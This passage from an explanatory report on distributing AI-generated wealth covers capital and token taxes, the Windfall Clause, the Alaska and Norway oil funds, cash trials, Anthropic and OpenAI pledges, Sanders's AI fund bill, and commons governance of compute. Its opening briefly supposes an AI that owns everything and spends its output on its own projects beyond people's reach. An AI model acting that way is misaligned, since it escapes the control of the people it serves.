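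In the second stage, even a consumption tax raises little, because the AI reinvests its output or spends it on its own projects. The same could happen if a few people owned the AI industry and already had everything they wanted. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such an AI to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on the AI's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 per cent.

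Suppose the AI's machines are worth $100 trillion and would grow by 20 per cent a year without the tax. A 4 per cent tax gives people $4.8 trillion in the first year and leaves the machines growing by about 15 per cent a year. A 15 per cent tax gives people $18 trillion at first but cuts growth to 2 per cent. After 11 years the lower tax brings in more each year, and after 30 years it brings in about ten times as much.

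People who need the money now might reasonably prefer the higher tax. In a version of the model where extra income loses its value faster as people get richer, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent. Both versions make the strong assumption that a government can make an AI that owns everything pay the tax.

Governments could also acquire shares before any of this happens. Korinek and Lockwood favor public funds and universal basic capital because shares raise revenue without discouraging investment and pay most if AI transforms the economy, which is when revenue from wage taxes would be falling. The shares would insure governments against that loss, but a government that buys them at the market price also pays for the growth that other investors already expect.

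### Taxing tokens

AI companies often charge by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should work out how to tax these sales. Under a 10 per cent token tax, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer used the model. Moving the data centre abroad wouldn't reduce the tax, and countries without AI companies would collect some revenue too.

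The AI company that owes the tax also knows best how many tokens it sold, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud provider, whose computers run the model, to check the count in up to three steps. The provider would first compare the AI company's figures with its own records. If that didn't settle the matter, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, the AI company would have to show auditors how the model had produced its answers.

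Researchers have not yet made the first two steps reliable. A company could secretly switch to a cheaper model or hide the tokens a model uses to reason. Cloud providers also have conflicts of interest as inspectors, because Google runs its own models in its own data centres, and both Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic. A business could avoid the system by downloading an open model and running it on its own chips. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to detect this, but that would be a large project just to enforce a sales tax.

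Political pressure could stop the tax before any of these problems arose. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries as large as the European Union could resist such threats, although a single country couldn't. They would also exempt small firms and phase the tax in only as AI profits become very large, so that companies have less reason to move or to stop innovating.

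The tax is also meant both to raise revenue and to protect workers from automation, and these aims partly conflict. Irwin and colleagues point out that governments tax workers more heavily than machines, which encourages companies to automate. Yet they follow Korinek and Lockwood in taxing only final consumers. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax, while a student who asked the same AI about her homework would. Exempting firms makes sense for raising revenue, since a tax on their finished products can collect the money later, but it does little to protect the accountants.

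Counting computing operations would be easier than counting tokens. Irwin and colleagues still prefer tokens, because a model might learn to write the same web page with half the operations, which would halve a tax on operations. But the token tax they propose is a percentage of the price, so it would also shrink if the company passed the saving on to customers. Only a fixed charge per token would avoid this.

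### A promise made before the windfall

A government might be unable to tax an AI company that had already become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the company sign a binding contract beforehand to give away part of its profits if they ever pass a set share of world output. The paper's illustrative rates, shown here for a world economy of $120 trillion, work like income tax brackets.

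| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would give away about $251 billion, a tenth of its profit. That could pay for a lot of medicine, but it is only about $30 a year for each person alive. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company that earned enough to owe anything, but several technology companies now earn enough to owe a little at the 1 per cent rate.

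Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where courts generally allow directors to give away shareholders' money if the donation is reasonable and could benefit the company, for example by winning public goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company signs it. They imagine a 1 per cent chance that a company will owe $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the promise costs about $650 million, only 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were a reasonable reward at the time and later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

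This argument gets weaker as a windfall gets closer. If the chance were 10 per cent and the payments began in ten years, the same calculation would put the cost at about $170 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders, so they have more freedom to sign. But they would be promising far more than a company signing in 2020 would have. A company that signed might also find it harder to attract investors if its rivals had promised nothing.

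Even a valid contract may be hard to enforce. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, Leike, an AI safety researcher, imagines a company with $11 trillion in profits. It could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause, while the people who drafted it might have had $10 million. He doubts that any court case has ever been much more lopsided than a thousand to one. His $10 trillion figure is too high, because the company would owe about $2 trillion under the brackets above. The company could still spend heavily on finding a loophole, although a clear contract and an honest judge would limit what its lawyers could achieve.

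A company might also escape more cheaply by selling its technology to a firm not bound by the clause before the windfall arrives. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English contract law, considers this case. A judge who thought the windfall was "remote speculation" might award very little in damages, so breaking the contract could cost less than keeping it. O'Keefe and colleagues had pointed out that the proceeds of a sale would count as profit under the clause, but an early sale might not bring in enough to trigger any payment.

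Promising shares instead of cash could make the clause easier to enforce, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something the other side can't buy elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest having the company pay both sides' lawyers and give the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court. They would make the shares non-voting, so the clause would spread income and some ownership but not control.

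### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. Its constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties to go into the Permanent Fund, and politicians can't spend the fund's principal. According to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), the fund has grown to $91.9 billion, or about $124,000 for each Alaskan. Each year the state may withdraw up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value. These withdrawals make up more than 66 per cent of the state's general fund revenue, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

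Most of that money no longer reaches people as cheques. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) covers the latest payment, which totals roughly $700 million, less than a fifth of the $3.8 billion that the fund sent to the state. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but it bought more than three times as much as $1,000 does now.

Until 2016, a formula in state law determined Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend. That year, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of its funding. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend must compete for funds in the annual budget like other spending. Politicians have chosen the amount ever since. It was $1,702 in 2024, including $298 for energy costs, according to Juneau Empire's *This year’s Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*. A year later, lawmakers wrote a flat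 $1,000 into the budget bill, as Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports.

In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, Keithley (2026) argues that paying for government by cutting the dividend is hardest on middle- and lower-income families. He campaigns for the dividend, but his claim is consistent with the arithmetic. A cut of $1,000 a person costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10% of a $40,000 income but 1% of a $400,000 income. Alaska has no state income tax that could spread the cost differently.

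Alaska's constitution has protected the fund's principal for half a century, but ordinary law did not protect the dividend for long once the government needed money. The government cut the dividend even though it is popular with voters. A state that wanted payments to continue after paid work ends would do well to protect both the payments and the fund in its constitution, though this would work only if the government obeyed the courts.

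The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether the dividend made Alaskans work less. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar employment trends before 1982. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They think some people cut their hours, but others found jobs because Alaskans spent the money in local businesses. This is reassuring about small payments today, but it doesn't show what people would do with an income they could live on. The extra spending also created jobs only because local businesses still needed workers.

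### Norway's fund

Norway saves its oil income in a fund that O'Keefe and colleagues valued at over $1 trillion in 2020. It has since grown to around $2 trillion, or about $350,000 per Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund each year, which is its expected return after inflation. That is roughly $10,500 per person, which Norwegians receive as public services rather than cheques. Trammell and Ho therefore consider Norway's fund closer to universal basic services than Alaska's is.

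The fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, spread across thousands of foreign companies. Its experience suggests that such small stakes bring little control. In November 2025 it voted against a pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but Tesla's other shareholders approved the package by a wide margin. Owning shares abroad also carries risks. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the fund could no longer sell its Russian shares, which had been worth about $3 billion.

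Norway shows that an elected government can leave an enormous sum mostly untouched for decades. But Norway had strong courts and honest officials before it found oil, and it still depends on its workers' taxes.

Other countries would also struggle to build a fund that large for each citizen. The United States would need about $80 trillion to pay every American $12,000 a year by withdrawing 5 per cent of the fund annually. Anthropic and OpenAI were together worth less than a twentieth of that in early December 2026. A fund that bought shares now could come closer if AI made them far more valuable, but the first people to need the income might have to wait for it.

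### Cash trials

In the largest recent American trial, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. The economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients of the larger payments worked about one or two hours less a week, and their income from other sources fell by roughly $1,500 to $2,000 a year. They used much of the extra time for leisure. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these gains then faded.

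The drop in work matters today because it reduces output and tax revenue, but it would matter very little if machines did all the work. The fading improvement in mental health would matter more then, but it is hard to interpret because the participants knew the money would stop after three years and most people around them still had jobs.

A larger trial in Kenya comes closer to a permanent income. The charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about $22 a month for twelve years. After about two years, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that people in these villages worked about as much as people in villages without payments. Many had moved from wage labour into their own businesses, such as small shops. They could do this because their neighbours had money to spend and no machine could run the shop more cheaply.

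Donors paid for the transfers in both countries, so nobody had to win an election or collect a tax to keep the money coming.

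## What have companies and governments committed to share so far?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised part of their value to the public. OpenAI's commitment is the firmest because a foundation already owns the shares, but by the end of 2025 the foundation had given away only a tiny fraction of their value. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every large American AI company, and President Trump has said he likes the idea of a public stake.

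### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, a month before it went public. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund will start with 5 per cent of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly. Anthropic gives AI's harm to workers as an example of a problem the fund could address.

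Anthropic set up the fund as a wholly owned company rather than a charity because a company allows more kinds of giving. A charity's directors must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can sue them if they don't. An owner normally controls a wholly owned company, so Anthropic's board could presumably delay or redirect the gifts unless the fund's own rules prevent it. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money. Anthropic did rule out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

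The fund probably can't vote its shares, because Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, generally bars companies from voting their own stock through a subsidiary. The rule is meant to stop managers from using those votes to keep themselves in office.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Their ordinary shares make up roughly a tenth of the company, so the pledge covers about 8 per cent of it. Anthropic says that the fund and earlier pledges together commit roughly 20 per cent of its shares to public benefit. The founders decide when to give and to whom, and a founder who broke the pledge would mainly risk embarrassment.

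Giving the money away would not by itself reduce the founders' control, because their 50.1 per cent of the general vote comes from a separate share with no claim on profits. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this vote elects three of the seven directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The people who might receive money from the fund have no vote in any of these decisions.

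### OpenAI's foundation and its proposals

The OpenAI Foundation has a claim on the company's wealth through its stake, which was 26 per cent in October 2025, and controls the company through its right to appoint directors. But the public has no vote on the Foundation's own directors, and nearly all of them also sat on the company's board when OpenAI adopted this structure, so the Foundation was not much of an outside check.

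OpenAI had once promised to share more. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, with any profit above the caps going to the nonprofit. If OpenAI had become valuable enough, the nonprofit could have received most of the profit. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps and gave the Foundation its present stake, plus a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the change after negotiating conditions.

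The loss may be smaller than it looks. Weiss (2026) argues in the *Arizona State Law Journal* that profit caps are often ineffective or easy to get around, especially when investors have strategic aims. For example, a cloud company that invests in an AI developer can profit by selling the developer computing power, which a cap on investment returns wouldn't limit. Even so, OpenAI renegotiated its largest promise to the public before any money came due.

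In April 2026, OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Anthropic has also suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. These are recommendations to governments and do not oblige either company to hand over shares.

Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, describes later reports, from July, that OpenAI had made a more specific offer to give the government 5 per cent of its shares, alongside other major AI companies. Cameron adds that, according to a later newspaper report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately denied any such plan.

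### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres and computing infrastructure, or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax of half its shares. Companies with other businesses, such as Google and Amazon, would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

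The companies would pay the tax with new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. It would issue another 100 to the government, which would then own half the company. An investor's 10 per cent stake would shrink to 5 per cent. If the company issued more shares later, it would owe the government a matching number.

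Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the AI sovereign wealth fund he has proposed in legislation would be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). It would pay out 5 per cent of its value a year, partly as direct payments and partly for things like health care, education and housing.

Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The bill would reserve seats for representatives of labour and privacy interests and for experts in AI safety and in managing large funds, according to its summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

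With half of the votes, the commissioners could block any decision that needs a majority, but they could not pass one if every other shareholder objected. In practice, many small shareholders never vote, so the commissioners would usually win at a listed company. They would also place directors on each company's board. American Action Forum reports that these directors would have to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety even at the expense of profits, and that other shareholders could not hold them liable for doing so.

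The bill has little chance of passing for now. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, although the general idea has supporters in both parties and in the industry. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

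### Trump's remarks and the stakes governments already hold

On 5 June, Trump called public ownership of part of the AI industry "a partnership with the American public" and promised to consider it, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports that he also planned to discuss "giving back something to the public" with AI executives and promised that the public would become very rich. Vice President Vance said that Trump supports a public stake, according to Tom's Hardware. When *TIME* asked Trump about it in the autumn, he said, "I might."

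He has not named a percentage or said who would vote the shares. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute says that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

Trump's administration has taken stakes in as many as thirty companies, and some of these deals separate ownership from control. In 2025 the government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. At U.S. Steel it received a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants but gives the government no share of the profits. Neither deal includes payments to households.

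China uses small stakes for control as well. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. China has also transferred 10 per cent of the shares in many state-owned companies to its pension funds, which spreads income without giving pensioners any say. A similar transfer could cover AI companies, but the largest Chinese developers are privately owned.

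Britain's plans are much smaller. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million, or about £7 per resident, to invest in British AI companies and support them in other ways. The investment minister, Jason Stockwood, said in January 2026 that people in government were discussing some form of basic income for workers displaced by AI, but this was not official policy.

The table compares the American commitments and proposals.

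| Commitment or proposal | Who owns the shares? | Who votes them? | Who receives the money? | Who can cancel it? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | A company Anthropic owns | Probably nobody | Whoever the fund chooses | Probably Anthropic's board | Announced, subject to stockholder approval |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | The founders, until they donate | The founders, until they donate | Causes they choose | Each founder | Public promises |
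| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The Foundation | The Foundation | Causes it chooses | Its directors, under state supervision | In force |
| OpenAI's reported 5 per cent offer | The federal government | Undecided | Undecided | OpenAI | Reported, then reportedly denied |
| Sanders's bill | A federal fund | Seven commissioners | People in the US, as cash and services | Congress | In committee |
| Trump's public share | Undecided | Undecided | "The public" | Trump | Remarks only |

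### What each would be worth to one person

Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Five per cent of that was $87.5 billion, enough for a one-time payment of $256 to each of the roughly 342 million US residents. By 4 December, the company was worth about $2.2 trillion, and the payment would have been about $320. Anthropic hasn't promised the money to Americans in particular. Divided among everyone alive, the December amount would be about $13 each.

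The next table uses values from early December, except for Sanders's $7 trillion estimate from June. It assumes that the OpenAI Foundation still owns 26 per cent of a company worth $1.25 trillion, though its stake is probably smaller now because OpenAI has since sold shares to new investors. The last two columns assume that a fund keeps the shares' value and pays out 5 per cent of it a year.

| | Total value | Per US resident, paid once | Per resident each year | Each year if values rise tenfold |
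|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund (5%) | $110 billion | $320 | $16 | $160 |
| Anthropic founders' pledges (8%) | $176 billion | $510 | $26 | $260 |
| OpenAI Foundation (26%) | $325 billion | $950 | $48 | $480 |
| OpenAI's reported offer (5%) | $63 billion | $180 | $9 | $90 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 | $10,200 |

At a 4 per cent payout, Sanders's fund would pay each resident about $820 a year instead of $1,020. Half of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading start-ups, would be worth about $1.7 trillion even at December prices, which would pay each resident about $250 a year. Most of the fund's $7 trillion would therefore have to come from other companies.

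If all these companies became ten times as valuable, Sanders's fund would pay a family of four about $41,000 a year. At today's prices, that could keep them out of poverty in much of the country. Anthropic's fund would pay the same family $640, unless its board added more shares.

The board could decline to add anything, and the most it could add depends on how Anthropic counts the steps. Suppose the baseline is the company's present value, and that value rises tenfold. If each step is a 50 per cent rise on the previous one, there are five full steps, since 1.5⁵ is about 7.6 and 1.5⁶ is about 11.4. The fund could then own 15 per cent of the company, enough to pay each resident $480 a year. If each step is half of the original baseline, there are 18 steps, and the fund could own 41 per cent and pay about $1,300.

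Payments so far are much smaller than any of these figures. The OpenAI Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 12 cents per American. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, or about 58 cents per American.

### Votes or cash

Cameron objects that Sanders's fund can't both vote its shares and raise money from them for long. Fast-growing technology companies reinvest their profits and pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise its 5 per cent and would lose votes with every sale.

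Half of Anthropic, for example, is worth $1.1 trillion, so the fund would need $55 billion a year from that holding alone. Mowshowitz reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, which works out to a profit of about $7.4 billion a year. Even if the company gave the fund its entire operating profit and other shareholders nothing, it would cover less than a seventh of the $55 billion. If the fund instead sold 5 per cent of its holding every year and received no new shares, its stake would shrink from 50 to about 30 per cent in a decade.

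The conflict would ease if the companies matured and earned enough to pay every shareholder a 5 per cent dividend, because the fund would then keep all its votes. The fund could also start with smaller payments. But it cannot both promise $1,000 a year now and keep half of the votes indefinitely if it relies on companies that need all their cash for data centres.

The $7 trillion estimate also relies on share prices set by investors who did not expect the government to take half of their companies. Sanders says he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. If slowing AI halved the companies' values, the yearly payment would fall to about $510. His office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. That is true in the sense that the government would not have paid for the shares, but anyone who had come to rely on the payments would lose income too.

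### Would an owner still regulate?

DeHaven argues that the government can't neutrally regulate companies it partly owns, since it also taxes, investigates and buys from them. If a new safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 20 per cent, the fund's yearly payout would fall by $70 billion, and each resident's share would fall from $1,020 to about $820. Many people might accept that loss for a safer technology, but a government already using the money for hospitals would find it harder to accept.

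Zuckerman suspects that this kind of protection is part of the appeal for the companies, which may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. If a company thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance that a future Congress will take half of its shares, giving up 5 per cent now to remove that risk costs no more than the expected loss. The same suspicion applies to Anthropic's fund, since generous gifts can win political support even when no money goes to politicians.

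Supporters can reply that the terms matter more than the motive, because a household's claim on 5 per cent of a company is worth the same whether the company gave it out of kindness or fear. The present offers, however, give households no such claim. Sanders's bill also tries to address the conflict of interest by requiring commissioners to promote public safety and protecting the fund's directors when they put safety ahead of profit. But commissioners must also maintain the fund's "financial solvency", and the bill's summary doesn't rank these goals. Cameron would prefer to regulate the companies by law and tax their owners. That would avoid the conflict, but it wouldn't give the government a vote on matters no law had anticipated, such as whether to start training a particular model.

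Critics also think it unwise to tie public income to a few companies in one industry. Norway's oil fund spreads its money over thousands of companies. DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private investors. Sanders answers, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit humanity. This is a reasonable argument for sharing, but much of that knowledge came from people outside the United States, who would get nothing from his fund.

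### Who would control the public's votes?

Sanders's bill is the only one of these proposals that clearly aims to take votes from the companies' current owners. The votes would go to seven commissioners, whom residents could influence only by electing a president and Congress and then waiting for vacancies.

American Action Forum fears cronyism, in which companies might use the government's directors to win contracts or keep competitors out, and their suppliers might put more effort into their relationship with the White House than into their products. It also warns that rivals could stop competing if one owner had seats on every AI company's board. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how the companies compete, but the government's directors would all pursue the same goals. People who fear a reckless race between AI companies might welcome some coordination,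 particularly an agreement to delay a dangerous model.

A president determined to misuse the commission would be a bigger problem. The limit of four members from one party and the need for Senate confirmation would make it harder to fill the commission with loyalists, but both safeguards depend on the president being unable to fire commissioners at will. Trump dismissed members of several supposedly independent commissions in 2025, and the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect while the legal challenges continued. If a president could do the same here, he or she could threaten to fire any commissioner who voted against the president's wishes, and so control half of the votes at every large AI company in the country.

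## Is common ownership a separate and workable outcome?

A commons is a resource that a community of users holds and governs under rules its members make, monitor and enforce, without a private owner or a state that acts as one. Its users would cast their own votes, whereas under Sanders's bill the public would own half of every large AI company but seven commissioners would vote on its behalf. Much of what researchers know about commons comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics.

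People also use the word "commons" for arrangements that work differently. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone, where each herder gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so the herders keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture. Ostrom replied that Hardin's pasture had no rules and no defined group of users, which makes it open access rather than a commons. Under state ownership, officials make the rules, and under a dividend, people receive money from a resource they don't run, as Alaskans do with their oil.

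### Counting cows in Törbel

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) describes Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people studied by the anthropologist Robert Netting. The villagers own their gardens, grain fields and vineyards privately but share the summer pastures, the forests and the paths between them. In 1483 the villagers signed articles founding an association to regulate the shared land. An outsider who bought a field in Törbel gained no right to the pasture, because existing members decided whom to admit.

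A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows up the mountain in summer than they can feed through the winter. The village doesn't have to measure the grass to limit the herd, and the rule is easy to check because the cows are already counted to work out each family's share of the cheese. An official fines families that exceed their quota and keeps half of each fine, which gives him a reason to look for violations.

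The cattle owners meet every year to elect officials and discuss the rules, and families with more cows usually owe more work on the roads and pastures. For timber, the village forester marks the trees that are ready to cut. Households fell them together and stack the logs in roughly equal piles. They then draw lots for the piles, so nobody gains by making one pile bigger.

The shared pasture has stayed productive for centuries. The villagers had private property next to it the whole time, so they knew of an alternative to sharing.

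Ostrom compared lasting commons like this one with others that had collapsed. The lasting ones had very different rules from one another but tended to share eight features. The last column below applies each feature to an imaginary data centre that its users own together.

| Feature | Example from Ostrom's cases | In a shared data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only Törbel's citizens may use the pasture | A list of the members and of the chips they share |
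| Costs in line with benefits | Families with more cows do more upkeep | Members who use more computing time pay more |
| Users can change the rules | Villagers vote on the statutes | Members vote on which work gets priority |
| Monitors who answer to the users | A local official enforces the cow quota | Members can inspect the usage records |
| Penalties that start small | Japanese villages took cash or sake for a minor offence and banished the worst offenders | A warning, then less computing time, then expulsion |
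| Quick and cheap settlement of disputes | Valencia's irrigators have a water court that meets every Thursday without lawyers | A panel of members decides within days |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Swiss authorities accept the villages' rules | The law lets members own and run the centre |
| Small groups inside larger ones | Villages manage pastures within cantons | Local groups elect a national body |

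*Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* (Ostrom, 2009) reports that of 33 studies testing these features, 24 supported them moderately or strongly and only one strongly contradicted them. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covers 91 studies and also finds good support. The evidence is solid for forests and fisheries, but none of it comes from data centres.

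### Which parts of an AI system could people share?

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's features to AI one layer at a time. The layers differ in whether one person's use leaves less for everyone else.

| Layer | Does one person's use leave less for others? | What would the members need rules for? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, software and tests | No | Who maintains them |
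| Model weights | No | Who pays for the next model |
| Data | No, but collecting and checking it takes work | Consent, quality and who may train on it |
| Compute | Yes | Who gets how much time, and who pays |
| Energy and land | Yes | Where to build, and who gets the power and cooling water |

Even the layers that people can copy freely need maintenance. A test of AI ability becomes useless once developers train their models on the answers, and shared software stops working if nobody updates it.

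Compute is the easiest layer to keep others from using, because chips are physical objects that an owner can count and lock up, and a handful of firms make nearly all the advanced ones. Members of a commons could monitor chips about as easily as Törbel's villagers count cows, but an outside owner could also easily refuse them access. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a commons in a single layer is fragile, because whoever controls another layer can take back what the members share. For example, if a community owns a model but rents the chips to run it, the chips' owner can raise the rent.

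### The same model with a thousand times the compute

Suppose a tenants' association and a property company download the same open-weight model. The association has one machine, which runs one copy, while the company has a thousand such machines.

If the association wants help understanding a lease, one copy is enough, and the explanation it gets will be as good as the one the company gets from its thousand copies.

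Now suppose both are looking for the same valuable invention, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it on any given day. The association's daily chance is 0.1 per cent and the company's is 63 per cent. The company will find it first more than 99 per cent of the time, and if it patents the invention, the association earns nothing from its identical model. Free weights therefore give everyone the model's knowledge, but whoever has more chips still has the advantage in a contest.

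*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that such advantages could shrink because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Suppose the association and the company also train their own models, and every thousandfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of the errors. If the association's model gets 10 per cent of questions wrong, the company's, with a thousand times the compute, gets 7 per cent wrong. If both budgets later grow a millionfold, the error rates fall to 4.9 and 3.4 per cent, and the gap halves from 3 points to 1.5. This is a good reason to expect small users to have decent models, but it doesn't help the association in the race for the invention, which the company wins by running more copies rather than a better model.

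Cheaper computing has the same limits. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). That makes advice about leases nearly free for everybody, but the company's chips also get cheaper.

The association could instead pool its machine with those of 999 similar groups. Together they would match the company, but only while they all worked on the same project. If they divided the time equally, each group would on average get back what it put in. Pooling would still help groups that need a lot of computing for one week and little for the rest of the year. They would need a rule like the cow quota, since several groups might want the whole cluster in the same week.

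### Who pays for the nearest attempts, and who decides?

Nobody has built a commons that covers every layer. Several projects share some of them.

| Attempt | Who pays? | Who decides? | What do people share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' open-weight models | The companies and their investors | The companies, within their governments' rules | A finished model |
| Public AI projects | Taxpayers and donors | Researchers and officials | Models, and sometimes computing time |
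| Data cooperatives | Members | Members | Data, and the money it earns |
| Collective bargaining over information | AI companies, through fees | Representatives of the people who produce the information | Payments, and limits on use |

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot release some of the strongest open-weight models. Users can run and adapt these models but have no vote on the next ones. China's government could restrict the releases, and Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that it hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control. A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new ones. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Meta would end its Llama series with Llama 4 and concentrate on closed models.

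*Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) points out that universities could run open models on their own machines, keep their data private and use the same hardware for other research. But it puts open models six months to a year behind the best closed ones, and warns that particle theorists who had to rely on them alone would be at a disadvantage.

**Public AI projects.** In 2022 BigScience, a research collaboration, trained a large multilingual model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released its weights. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, now has more than 10 million hours of chip time on public machines, which a company with 100,000 chips could use up in about four days. Tan and colleagues, some of whom work on such projects, call the consortium's models so far "unremarkable" compared with the leading open ones. They want governments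 to pay for running models as well as training them, because weights are useless to anyone who can't afford the chips. A nonprofit, the Public AI Inference Utility, already runs models on a small scale with donated compute. But users of most public supercomputers share a resource without governing it, because officials decide who is eligible.

**Data cooperatives** come closest to Ostrom's model. Members pool their data, much as credit union members pool savings, then vote on who may use it and divide the proceeds. Their main weakness is that they rarely own enough compute to do much with the data themselves.

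### Bargaining over information

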